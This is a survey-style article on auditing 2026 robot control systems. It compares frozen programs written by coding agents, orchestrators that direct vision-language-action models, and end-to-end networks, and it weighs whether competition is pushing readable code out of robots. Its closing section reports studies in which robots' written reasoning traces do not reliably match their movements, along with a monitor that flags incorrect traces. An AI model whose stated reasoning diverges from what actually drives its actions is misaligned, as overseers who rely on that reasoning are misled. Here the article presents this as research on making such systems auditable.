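Developers can recover more of the checks by letting an agent practise first and then freezing the code it writes. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), while learning to press a lift button, Astra wrote an unprompted short program that used camera feedback to guide the arm. The team saved the program as a reusable skill. An engineer can read and test such a program before anyone uses it again.

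*PyRUA-REAL* (2026) applies the idea to whole tasks. Its agent writes programs during practice and does not change them during testing. On RoboDojo's precision tasks, these frozen programs succeeded 74% of the time, against 38% for PyRUA-Lean. On the generalisation tasks, they succeeded 41% of the time, against 43%. The two sets of results come from separate evaluations, so small differences mean little, but the frozen programs were clearly competitive.

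Frozen code can still rely on parts that nobody can read. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) describes agents that improved a Python controller for RoboDojo over 50 rounds, for $472 in model fees. The controller scored 62.1 out of 100 on arrangements the agents had not seen, but during a task it may call π0.5 to produce movements and query a language model up to 20 times. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test in which each model practises a task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and is then tested on ten new scenes. A reviewer could read the notes and code, but the model would still determine how to use them.

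Frozen programs work best when the robot's surroundings resemble those in which the agent practised. In tests by Jia and colleagues, ASPIRE's frozen programs succeeded in 70 of 75 simulated trials but only 3 of 25 trials on the real robot.

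## Where does code remain in robots that use a vision-language-action model?

A program that controls a robot does not have to do the delicate work itself. It can call a VLA to fold a towel, just as it calls an object detector to find one. Developers combine code with VLAs in three main ways:

- A program or coding agent calls the VLA as one of its functions.
- A reasoning model called an orchestrator sends the VLA one written step at a time, and there is no program.
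- Code helps to produce the training data but does not control the finished robot.

### Programs and coding agents that call a VLA

This arrangement is older than the coding agents of 2026. *CodeDiffuser* (2025) used model-written code to connect a vision-language model to a network that had learned movements from demonstrations. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Robotics*, later ran more than 470,000 simulated trials to find out which designs work best. In their basic design, a general-purpose model writes a Python program and revises it after failed practice attempts, keeping a revision only if it raises the success rate. The team then freezes the program, which runs without further help from the model that wrote it. Part of such a program might look like this:

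```python
1  cube = find_3d("red cube")
2  move_to(cube, height=0.10)
3  vla("grasp the red cube", max_steps=100)
4  if not holding():
5      move_to(find_3d("red cube"), height=0.10)
6      vla("grasp the red cube", max_steps=100)
```

An engineer can see when this program will call the VLA, which instruction it will send and how many attempts it will make. Lines 3 and 6 don't show how the gripper will approach the cube, or whether it will go to the cube at all.

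On the altered tasks of LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 had a success rate of 58.6% alone and 95.4% with programs written by Claude Opus 5.5. On RoboMME, where a robot has to remember earlier events, another VLA scored 50% alone and 89.7% with a program. The programs benefited from 5 to 40 practice episodes per task, while the VLAs' weights stayed the same.

On the standard LIBERO tasks, which π0.5 had trained on, the program made little difference. π0.5 succeeded 97.2% of the time alone and 96.1% with the program. In nearly all the successful runs on familiar tasks like these, the program passed the job to the VLA. On altered tasks, it gave the VLA smaller steps or used conventional movement functions instead. An auditor therefore learns least from the program about the tasks that the VLA does best. If VLAs improve, developers will have less reason to write detailed programs around them.

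Lai and colleagues also tested a version that calls general-purpose models for help when the frozen program fails. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, this raised the success rate from 65.6% to 77.3%. More than half the runs finished without help. In the others, once the program failed, the robot switched from code that an engineer could have reviewed to model decisions that nobody had reviewed.

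*Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent less freedom. The agent, either Codex or Claude Code, cannot add new functions. For a robot arm on a table, it has six conventional functions for actions such as moving the gripper or turning the wrist, and a seventh, `VLA_ACT`, which runs the VLA in short bursts until a stopping condition holds. Each call is a line of structured text containing the function's name and settings. The agent first practises a task with one arrangement of the objects and saves the sequence of calls that worked.

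On LIBERO-PRO, the VLA alone succeeded in 50% of trials, compared with 72.1% when Codex directed it and 82.4% when Claude Code did. Much of the improvement came from retrying. In one run, the VLA failed to pick up a box of cream cheese. The agent detected this on the way to the basket, moved back and called the VLA again.

Zhang and colleagues can also turn saved calls into a fixed routine, which they call Flash Mode. A vision-language model locates the objects, and the robot then makes the saved calls in order, with a few checks and retries set in advance. An engineer could review the routine before the robot uses it. These routines succeeded in 72.6% of 800 trials, but that figure is inflated because the team picked the best routine for each task using the same test arrangements.

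An agent can also write code that combines several calls, which changes what is logged. Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, compared this with making each call separately, using GPT-6 Astra with the same functions and VLAs. Code succeeded in 71.7% of 700 simulated trials and separate calls in 63.1%. Each separate movement call automatically returned three camera images to the model, whereas code returned only what it requested. In one run, one piece of code replaced four calls and returned five lines of text and no image. A developer who saved only the model's conversation would keep less evidence from the more successful system, so the robot's software should record the images.

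### Orchestrators that send written steps

In March 2025, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER controlled a robot by writing code. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system in which the model's successor, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, acts as an orchestrator and directs a VLA instead. If a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator can look up the traveller's itinerary and the weather forecast, then send the VLA an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA turns the instruction into movements, sometimes after breaking it into smaller written steps. The orchestrator uses camera images to determine when the instruction has been completed, then sends the next one.

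Google tested the system on eight long tasks with two types of two-armed robot. One task required a web search to sort rubbish correctly, and another took nine steps to put blocks in a drawer. The VLA alone scored at most 44% for progress on any task, while the full system often scored close to 80%. Google also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as the orchestrator and classified the failures by cause.

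| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator made a wrong plan or sent a wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| The system ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| The VLA did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

The better orchestrator halved the failure rate seen with Gemini 2.5 Flash, mainly by planning better. The VLA also failed less often, perhaps because it received clearer instructions, but its share of all failures rose from 29% to 41%. A log of the instructions would let an auditor find many of the planning errors, but it would not explain why the VLA failed to complete a step. Better planning can therefore leave a larger share of the remaining failures unexplained by the log.

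*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the version that Google released in July. A developer declares a VLA as a tool, and the orchestrator calls it like any other function. The orchestrator follows continuous video and can plan the next step while the robot is still moving. According to Parada, it can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

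Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists both code execution and function calling for the standard version of the model. The streaming version, intended for tasks where delays matter, supports function calling but not code execution. A robot that depends on the streaming version therefore receives its steps as separate calls, and engineers have no program from the orchestrator to review.

Robots can also use general-purpose models as orchestrators. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) describes Pigey, a system in which Claude Opus 4.7 directed a real robot arm. Pigey uses conventional motion planning to pick up rigid objects and π0.5 to handle cloth, cables and objects inside containers. After each planned grasp, a sensor measures the gap between the gripper's fingers to check that they are holding something.

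In 150 trials on 30 tasks, π0.5 alone succeeded 16.7% of the time, conventional planning alone 48.7% and Pigey 97.3%. Most of the tasks required reasoning, such as choosing an ingredient for ratatouille, so an orchestrator like Pigey would probably help less with ordinary instructions. On simple pick-and-place tasks, π0.5 succeeded 95% of the time and Pigey 100%.

The orchestrator in *RoboClaw* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has more control over the VLA while it is running. It can check the robot's status, stop the VLA, switch to one trained for a different skill or call a person. *RoboClaw* reports a 25% improvement in success on long tasks over its comparison methods. The status checks also give auditors log entries from the middle of a step.

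### Code that helps to train the network

Simulated demonstrations often come from programs. Li and colleagues note that in RoboTwin 2.0, models wrote code for simulated tasks and corrected it using simulator feedback. A VLA can learn from the resulting movements, and the robot then works without the code.

In *From Code to Action*, Peschl, Mazzaglia and Dijkman (2025) kept more of the code's structure. They ran hand-written programs on a simulated robot, saved the successful runs and labelled each movement with the function call that produced it. They then trained a vision-language model to write the appropriate call for each camera image, and a second network to imitate the movements labelled with that call. This pair generalised better to new tasks than a network that received only the overall task description.

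The finished system still writes lines that look like code, but the computer doesn't execute them. The second network receives a line such as `pick(red_cube)` as one of its inputs, but nothing forces the network to reach for the cube. An auditor who mistook these lines for the robot's program would trust them too much. Peschl and colleagues present their method partly as a way to use a scripted robot's readable code to train a network that replaces that code. The learned robot needs only cameras and its own joint readings, whereas the scripted one needs many sensors and careful calibration.

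*Embodied First Exam* (2026) identifies a related approach, in which an agent trains a policy and then uses it to control the robot. An engineer may be able to read the agent's training code, but the resulting network is as hard to read as any other.

### An illustrative log

The following invented log shows a robot arm whose orchestrator uses conventional planning for rigid objects and a VLA for cloth, as Pigey does. The VLA issues 15 commands a second, up to 300 per call, which is also Pigey's limit.

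| Time | Log entry | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Instruction: put the banana in the bowl, then fold the towel | What the person asked for |
| 2 s | `look()` returned banana, bowl, glass, towel | Which objects the detector reported |
| 5 s | `pick("banana")` moved to (0.41, 0.12, 0.03); fingers stopped 34 mm apart | Which object the orchestrator chose, where the gripper went, and that it held something |
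| 12 s | `place("bowl")` released at (0.55, −0.08, 0.15) | Where the gripper let go |
| 18 s | `vla("fold the towel in half", max_steps=300)` | What the orchestrator told the VLA to do, and the time limit |
| 18–38 s | 300 commands of seven numbers each | Which movements the VLA commanded, but not why |
| 38 s | `vla` returned "step limit reached" | That the VLA used all its time, but not that it folded the towel |
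| 40 s | `look()` returned banana, bowl, towel | That the detector no longer reported the glass |
| 43 s | Orchestrator's note: "The towel is folded"; `done()` | What the orchestrator concluded, but not whether it was right |

Suppose someone later finds the glass broken on the floor. The planned movements at the start have named targets and coordinates, so the auditor can check whether either passed close to the glass. If neither did, the accident probably happened during the VLA call. That call lasted 20 seconds, nearly half the run, and the auditor's only record of it is a five-word instruction and 2,100 numbers. The numbers may show the arm swinging towards the glass, but not whether the VLA had detected it.

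With a bare VLA, this gap would have covered the whole run. The orchestrator could have narrowed the gap further by sending three shorter instructions (grasp the near edge of the towel, lay it over the far edge, press it flat). If the orchestrator had also checked the table after each one, the auditor could have placed the accident within about seven seconds.

Shorter steps can also improve performance. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) tested how long a VLA should run before the orchestrator takes over again. Shorter steps generally gave better results but required more computing, and long ones could use up the time available for a task with several parts. The team recommends four to eight seconds. Even a four-second step would contain 2,800 numbers on π0's two-armed robots.

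### Does the VLA follow the written step?

Galanti and colleagues compare the auditability of several robot systems. They rate Pigey's as "explicit", because its decisions appear as tool calls, and π0.5's as "black-box". "Explicit" fairly describes how Pigey chooses its steps, but whenever Pigey calls π0.5, π0.5 still determines the movements. The log of such a hybrid is therefore a reliable account of what the robot did only if the VLA follows its instructions.

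VLAs often fail when their instructions change. Fu and colleagues changed the instructions in LIBERO-PRO, and π0.5 almost always failed. In the same kind of test, Zhang and colleagues found that a version of π0.5 with further training did better, but on its own it still succeeded only about 52% of the time. An auditor therefore needs test results for the exact version in the robot.

In Galanti and colleagues' trials of π0.5 alone, the model's first error was choosing the wrong object in 86 of 150 attempts. It moved almost the same way whether the instruction was for the vegetarian item or the dangerous one. These results overstate the problem for hybrids, because an orchestrator can work out which object is meant and name it. Pigey's orchestrator is prompted to send short, concrete commands for this reason. The 9% to 13% rate at which Google's VLA failed to complete steps is closer to what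 would happen in a hybrid, although it also includes cases where the VLA attempted the right step but failed to carry it out.

Extra training for a particular workplace can make the problem worse. Hu and colleagues compared three VLAs under the same orchestrator. The worst was a small model that had been further trained on demonstrations from the test environment, and it did especially badly on long tasks. They think this training made it worse at following instructions, including slightly reworded ones. A company that retrains a VLA to do one job better should therefore check that it still follows the orchestrator's other instructions.

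A check after each step can reveal some mismatches. A finger sensor shows that the gripper is holding something, but only the images show which object it is. Orchestrators can misjudge those images. Two of Pigey's four failures occurred because it wrongly concluded that it had succeeded. When Hansen and Xu tested Gemini Robotics ER 2 on video, it correctly identified which of five stages of completion a task had reached 57.4% of the time. Its average error in locating the moment of a key event was 0.96 seconds. An auditor should treat an orchestrator's "step complete" entry as an estimate and keep the video.

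### The five checks on hybrids

How much a hybrid preserves of each check depends on what its code does.

| Check | Fixed program that calls a VLA | Orchestrator that sends steps | Code used only for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the policy before it runs | When it may call the VLA, and with which instructions | The available tools, but not the steps | Only how developers made the training data |
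| Testing it by machine against rules | The program's own logic | Each call, before the robot carries it out | Test cases, as for a bare VLA |
| Bounding what it can do | Which calls it can make, and for how long | Which tools it can call, and for how long | No limits from the code |
| Reproducing a run | The program's calls, from recorded results | The recorded calls, but not reliably the choice of calls | The same full record as for a bare VLA |
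| Locating a fault | Usually the call where it arose | Usually the call where it arose | When the movement went wrong, but seldom why |

A fixed program keeps the most auditability, because an engineer can test every path through it. A model checker like the one Yang and colleagues used could prove that the cube program calls the VLA at most twice, but not that the arm will avoid a glass. The checker would have to assume that each VLA call might leave any object within reach in any position, so it could prove almost no rule about those objects.

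Limiting the instructions is weak protection, because a VLA that never receives the word "throw" may still fling an object. The time limit is more reliable, because ordinary software counts the commands and stops the VLA when the count reaches the maximum.

Software can also enforce rules about the order of calls. Pigey's orchestrator cannot end a task unless its previous call was a fresh look at the scene, and an auditor can confirm from the log that this rule was always followed. In the invented run, the orchestrator looked at the scene before finishing but ended the task without reporting that the glass had gone.

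## Is competition pushing readable code out of robots?

A developer can keep some auditability by putting a VLA under a program, but has to think the program is worth the trouble. One worry is that competition will push companies to drop the readable parts if customers reward robots that can do more but won't pay extra for robots that people can check. The evidence only partly supports this. Investors have put huge sums into learned robot models, but the switch to these models began before most of that money arrived. In the best-documented case of a network replacing robot code, engineers rather than a language model had written the code.

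### Papers and product releases

HumanSignal, a company that sells data-labelling tools, counted 1,228 robotics papers with an explicit VLA framing between February 2023 and June 2026. The number published grew fivefold in a year, while the number of all robotics papers grew by 127%, so the VLA share more than doubled. The company has a commercial interest in the field, but its count shows the same trend as Reuss's figures for ICLR. It also leaves out code-as-policy papers, though the many coding-agent papers of 2026 suggest that these have been increasing too.

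Commercial releases also came quickly in 2026. Figure announced Helix 02 early in the year, and Physical Intelligence published π0.7 in April. Google followed with Gemini Robotics 2 in July, Skild AI with S1 in August, Figure with Helix 2.5 in September, and Google with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November.

Some released models are open only to selected customers. According to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026), Google made its orchestrator, Gemini Robotics ER 2, available through its public developer site but limited the VLA to early-access partners. An outside auditor could therefore test the model that plans the robot's steps but not the one that moves it.

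### Robots in paid use

Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company, sells control software for robots that other companies make. By September its software ran on hundreds of robots at more than 60 companies, up from eight earlier in the year (Popa, 2026, *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*). Revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000 and all the revenue came from these robots, customers were paying an average of more than $100,000 a year per robot.

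Most of those robots probably do not run S1, which can learn a task from one video of a person doing it. Skild had tested S1 at an NVIDIA factory in Houston and planned to deploy it in the real world by 2027, according to *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026).

Physical Intelligence is at an earlier stage. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced the test version of its cloud service and showed several companies using its models. One of these companies, Actor, had a wheel loader fill a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah with nobody in the cab. But Physical Intelligence still had no revenue in late October, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026).

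智东西 reported that another partner, Robot.com, had almost 40 wheeled humanoids working for about a dozen customers by June. Robot.com was still developing a custom model with Physical Intelligence for these robots, so they may have been running other software.

Humanoids get much of the publicity but do little paid work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) examined the accounts of Agility Robotics, which listed on the US stock market in November. In the first half of 2026, Agility had revenue of $174,362 and sold no robots. It had commitments from nine facilities, but only one customer had confirmed a deployment. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and that only a few thousand are working. Most of the others went to entertainment.

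Industrial robots far outnumber these machines. Factories installed 542,000 of them in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), and a little over 600,000 in 2025. At least 3.8 million of the 5 million in use must therefore date from before 2024, when VLAs were still mostly laboratory systems. Nearly all of these older robots presumably run fixed programs or movements that an operator recorded. Even if all 20,000 humanoids ran VLAs, they would equal only 0.4% of the industrial robots in use.

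The gap will not close quickly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* forecasts 655,000 new industrial robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Cost is one obstacle to learned robots that do more varied work. In *Physical AI*, a November 2026 article with the same title as the survey, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya cites Anthropic research that found robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of US work time.

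### What Helix 02 replaced

Figure's Helix 02 is the clearest example of a company replacing a large body of robot code with a network. Figure says the network, called System 0, replaced 109,504 lines of C++. It has 10 million parameters, about 0.3% as many as π0. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 environments at once, to imitate over 1,000 hours of human movement.

Conventional humanoids use a state machine, a program that switches the robot between set modes (walk, stop, stabilise, reach, grasp, walk again). Figure objects to this older approach because it considers the handoffs between controllers slow and brittle. But the handoffs are useful to auditors because each one has a written condition that engineers can test and log.

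The number of lines is a poor measure of what auditors lost. One engineer reading 200 lines an hour would need about 550 hours to finish, and would still struggle to predict from the code alone when the robot would fall over. System 0 is also easier to test than a VLA because it receives no camera images. Its inputs are the robot's joint states and body motion, which a simulator can vary systematically.

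The connection between the upper two networks may matter more. Google's orchestrator sends its VLA a written instruction, but in Helix 02 the slow network that interprets language passes goals to the faster one as latents, which are lists of numbers. An investigator could save the latents but could not tell from them that the robot was meant to carry the bowls to the counter. Unless Figure also records the steps in words, its robot has no equivalent of the log that makes a hybrid easier to audit.

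Figure's main demonstration was a four-minute dishwasher task with 61 actions. The Decoder pointed out that the dishes were plastic and that it was unclear how the robot would handle a different kitchen. Figure later tested the successor, Helix 2.5, in 30 unfamiliar homes, where the robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Figure had evidently made its robots more general, but they were still far from dependable.

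### The competition argument

Helix 02 fits a broader argument about why robots might become harder to audit:

1. Developers compete on how dexterous and general their robots are.
2. VLAs do better on both than readable programs.
3. Buyers do not pay extra for auditability.
4. Developers therefore adopt VLAs and give auditability up.

The last step also assumes that developers had auditable systems to give up, and that they could not keep them without falling behind.

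### Do developers compete on dexterity and generality?

Investors are paying for general-purpose robots. Robotics and physical AI start-ups raised $27.6 billion in 2025, more than twice the previous year's total, according to PitchBook figures cited in *Physical AI funding cannot bypass deployment economics* (O'Shei, 2026). The trend continued in 2026. FieldAI, which makes software for other companies' robots, was raising $700 million at a valuation of $10 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Robot software startup FieldAI is set to raise $700M*). Skild closed a round in January, with NVIDIA and Samsung among the backers (Tutova, 2026, *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*).

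| Company | Investment | Paid use |
|---|---|---|
| Skild AI | $1.4 billion raised, at a valuation of $14 billion | Hundreds of robots at more than 60 companies |
| Physical Intelligence | In talks for at least $1 billion, at a valuation of about $20 billion | Commercial work by partners, but no revenue by late October |
| Agility Robotics | About $465 million raised by listing, at a valuation of $2.5 billion | $174,362 of revenue in six months |

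The company with the highest valuation in the table has no revenue, so investors must be valuing what its models might eventually do.

Company statements also emphasise new abilities. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, described the team's disbelief when S1 first flipped a pancake, a task absent from its training data. Google promoted Gemini Robotics 2 partly by showing that it could tie knots and seal a ziplock bag. But InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer* (2026) also lists reliability, learning speed and safer operation among the aims of Google's newest model.

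Some investors are backing specialised machines. Andreessen Horowitz led a $1.7 billion investment in Atoms, the industrial AI company of Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick. Palihapitiya reports that Kalanick thinks humanoids suit small-scale tasks in places built for people, while industrial work needs machines designed for one job. A specialised machine needs a general policy less, so its maker is freer to use fixed programs. Enthusiasm for humanoids also has limits. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics shelved a stock listing and Chinese regulators slowed a rush of humanoid companies to the market.

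Fast releases can reduce auditability even if no company intends it. Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5 about 15 weeks after version 2. One robot running continuously and making an attempt every two minutes could complete about 75,000 trials in that time. Showing that the failure rate on a task is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials, so the robot could do this for only two tasks. A company could use more robots or keep customers on the older version for longer, but results from the old model would not show how reliable the new one was.

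### Do VLAs win that competition?

VLAs have a clear advantage over generated programs when a robot has to handle cloth or react quickly, but their advantage in generality is less certain. Skild reports that S1 succeeds 96% of the time on tasks it has seen and 66% on tasks it has not. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reviews evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

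Buyers have trouble judging these claims because laboratories use different metrics and test procedures. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which covers 582 papers, argues that VLAs are advancing faster than researchers can reliably evaluate them. A company that buys a VLA for its generality may therefore be relying on a score that does not apply to its building. Developers also face pressure to improve their scores on published tests, and standard success rates do not measure whether anyone can explain a failure.

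The second premise has also weakened since general-purpose models overtook dedicated robot models in Playground's index. If buyers want generality, they may choose systems that write code, though that would not restore the old auditability. Competition favours whichever system performs best, which need not be a VLA, and developers can switch designs as results change.

### What do buyers pay for?

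O'Shei argues that buyers care most about uptime, the share of time that a robot is working. If an arm misjudges the friction of a package on a warehouse conveyor, the whole line may stop until a person intervenes. Enough of these interruptions can cancel the savings in labour. This is one blogger's analysis, not a survey of buyers, but it suggests that buyers might pay for some forms of auditability even if they don't call it that. A factory that loses money whenever its line stops has good reason to find out quickly whether the camera, the gripper or the policy caused the fault.

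A developer can often fix a fault in a VLA by retraining it, without finding the cause, whereas an engineer debugging a program would look for the faulty line or primitive. Physical Intelligence's partners met problems such as a garment that was inside out and a part that landed in the wrong position. They usually collected demonstrations, trained the model, tested it and used the remaining failures to decide what to collect next. After four days of this, one partner, Almond, had a model for smoothing the edges of metal parts. If this process is quick and cheap enough, a buyer may see little value in an explanation of the fault.

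Some buyers also need robots to behave predictably around people. According to The Robot Report, Google promoted Gemini Robotics ER 2's ability to detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Google called this a key requirement of the safety standards for robots that share a workspace with people. But buyers can demand a safe stop without asking for a readable policy, so developers may meet the need for predictability by adding safety functions and leaving the VLA as it is.

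Skild's sales show that more than 60 companies will accept robots with learned control. Those companies may still value auditability, because they may not have had the option of an equally capable robot with readable code. To measure how much buyers value auditability, a seller would have to offer two robots that perform similarly, one easier to audit, and see how much more customers would pay for the more auditable one.

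Even a good estimate of what buyers would pay could leave out other people's interests. A robot's owner benefits from faster work, while a person it injures may need to know why it moved. Accident investigators and insurers can also need that information, but they usually have no say in which robot the owner buys, so a market could supply too little auditability even if every buyer chooses sensibly. This is the best reason to take the competition argument seriously.

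### Did competition cause the shift?

The order of events suggests that competition was not the original cause. RT-2 appeared in 2023, before the investment boom that Lee traces to it, and Physical Intelligence's founders started the company the following year. Investors then paid for larger datasets and more robots, which helped VLAs improve. Competition probably sped up the change, but researchers first adopted VLAs because networks could use knowledge from the web and perform movements that programs handled badly. University groups that sell no robots have adopted VLAs too, although they compete for publications and funding.

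There was also little generated code to displace. Code as Policies was ten months old when Google introduced RT-2. Factories already had millions of robots, but engineers or operators had programmed them. When a factory replaces such a program with a VLA, it may lose code that someone has reviewed and used for years. That is a larger loss for auditability than dropping a program a language model wrote seconds earlier.

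The competition argument would have stronger support if a company removed a readable layer because maintaining or reviewing it slowed the company down, even though the layer worked as well as its replacement. Helix 02 comes closest, but Figure says the older controllers produced worse movement. Ambi Robotics, Goldberg's package-sorting company, has kept separate modules and still found customers. But sorting packages is much narrower work than tidying a home, and commercial pressure to use one general model is greater where tasks vary more.

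### The same choice in self-driving cars

Car companies faced this choice on a larger scale. In early 2024, Tesla announced in its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving that a single end-to-end network would handle driving on city streets, replacing more than 300,000 lines of hand-written C++. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's work on the software, defended the design by arguing that programmers cannot write good rules for every judgement, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly enter the oncoming lane to avoid it. He also said the network could produce outputs for engineers to inspect, including a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings.

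Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, explained its own position that December in the essay *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*. Waymo also relies on large neural networks trained end to end, and does not argue for hand-written driving code. But its system keeps explicit descriptions of objects and roads alongside the network's internal numbers, and uses them to help check the paths the network proposes. An investigator can find out whether the system registered a cyclist and where it placed them, which is much harder with a network that outputs only steering and speed.

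Tesla and Waymo have different incentives. Tesla has sold most of its software to drivers who must watch the road and take over when necessary. Waymo carries passengers without a driver, so it has to persuade regulators and the public that the car is safe. A company in Waymo's position can gain commercially from a system that outsiders can check more easily. A robot maker may have a similar incentive if its customers need permission to operate the robot near people, or if the maker is liable for accidents.

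The safety record does not show which design is better. Waymo's own studies have found far fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, which is good evidence that its cars are safer on the roads where they operate. But the studies do not show how much of the difference comes from the explicit descriptions. Waymo's cars also use lidar and radar as well as cameras and drive in selected areas, whereas Tesla relies mainly on cameras and its customers drive almost anywhere. Human drivers also prevent some crashes that Tesla's software would otherwise cause.

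Comparing Tesla's software before and after version 12 would remove some of these differences, because the cars and their cameras were largely the same. But Tesla changed the training data along with the design, and drivers may supervise a smoother system less closely. Measuring rare accidents also takes a lot of driving. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower.

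Robot makers have even less evidence to compare. A mile of driving is at least a common unit, but an hour of robot work may mean moving identical boxes behind a fence or making a bed in a stranger's home.

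## Can a model's reasons for moving be recovered?

A log of a VLA's commands shows how the robot moved, but not why. Researchers are trying to recover the reasons by training models to write out their reasoning before they move, searching the network's internal activity for recognisable concepts, and building detectors that flag runs that are going wrong. Each method gives an auditor useful clues, but none yet explains a robot's decisions as reliably as a program does.

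### Reasoning written before the movement

Language models often do better on hard problems when they first write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought. In 2024, a team led by Michał Zawalski applied it to robots with embodied chain-of-thought, which trains a VLA to reason in text before it outputs an action. The text becomes part of the network's input, so it can influence the movement. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Zawalski's team raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80% by using human feedback to rewrite the text once per run.

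The VLA in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* writes similar text, called a thinking trace. As a humanoid packed a bag, each trace gave the next step, such as picking up a water bottle with the right hand, and then described how each arm would move. When the bottle slipped and landed near the left hand, the next step in the trace was to pick it up with that hand. Google reports that the model makes considerably more progress on multi-step tasks when it writes these traces. Google also argues that the traces make the robot safer and easier to trust, because people can see what it plans to do next.

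A trace can improve a robot's performance without explaining its movements. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model, on 200 road scenes. One had received extra training by reinforcement learning, which often improved the planned path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They also point out that a trace can fit both the scene and the movement while the network computes the movement some other way. An auditor cannot detect this by reading the trace. Someone has to change the trace and see whether the movement changes.

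### Changing the trace

*Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a test that interrupts a model's reasoning after each step and forces the model to act. If the action is already close to the one the model takes after its full reasoning, the remaining steps had little influence on the action.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the entire reasoning trace in DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a new trace before each chunk of ten commands. They ran the same 100 simulated episodes with each kind of trace.

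| Trace the model received | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Claims about what the gripper holds reversed | 87% |
| Claims about which object is which altered | 87% |
| Claims about position altered | 88% |
| Intended action reversed, such as "grasp" to "release" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences from the model's own trace is statistically significant, although a test of this size could miss an effect of up to about 10 percentage points. Changing the traces did have some influence, altering the gripper command in 19% to 27% of the affected chunks, but the changes didn't match the new text. In a larger set of runs, when the trace included grasping or releasing, the gripper moved as described in only 9% of cases, moved the opposite way in 15%, and barely moved in 76%. Some of that 76% may be harmless, since a chunk is short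 and the gripper might close in a later one, but this explanation is less convincing for the 15% that moved the opposite way.

Trinh and colleagues got a very different result from the same model. They used ten simulated tasks that all start from the same scene, so only the words identify the task. They then swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the trace or both, and ran 600 episodes for each combination.

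| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

The trace mattered a great deal here. In one run, the instruction was to turn on the stove, but the altered trace mentioned a cream cheese box, and the robot picked up the box. The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that a trace matters most when the model has no other source for the goal. In three other groups of tasks, where the scene gave more information, naming the wrong objects in the trace reduced success by only 3 to 6 points.

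In the runs behind the 76.5% figure, the trace named the wrong objects throughout, yet the robot usually did what the instruction asked. An auditor who trusted the trace would have been wrong about which object the robot was handling.

In other models, traces can be more closely connected to movement. Karnik and colleagues also tested Alpamayo 1.5, from the same family as the driving model that Foutter's team studied. In one scene, the car was turning left at a yellow arrow, but the model's reasoning relied on the green light for traffic going straight. When they substituted correct reasoning, the car slowed towards a stop. They also built a monitor that predicts whether a trace will be correct and steers the model towards better wording. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the monitor cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. With DeepThinkVLA, it raised the accuracy of claims about what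 the gripper was holding from 69% to 90%, but the robot's success rate stayed at about 78%.

The monitor caught 84% of DeepThinkVLA's incorrect traces and wrongly flagged 13% of the correct ones. Another AI model judged about 43% of the traces in that test to be incorrect. The usual rate of incorrect traces is probably lower, because the team had selected scenes in which DeepThinkVLA contradicted itself.

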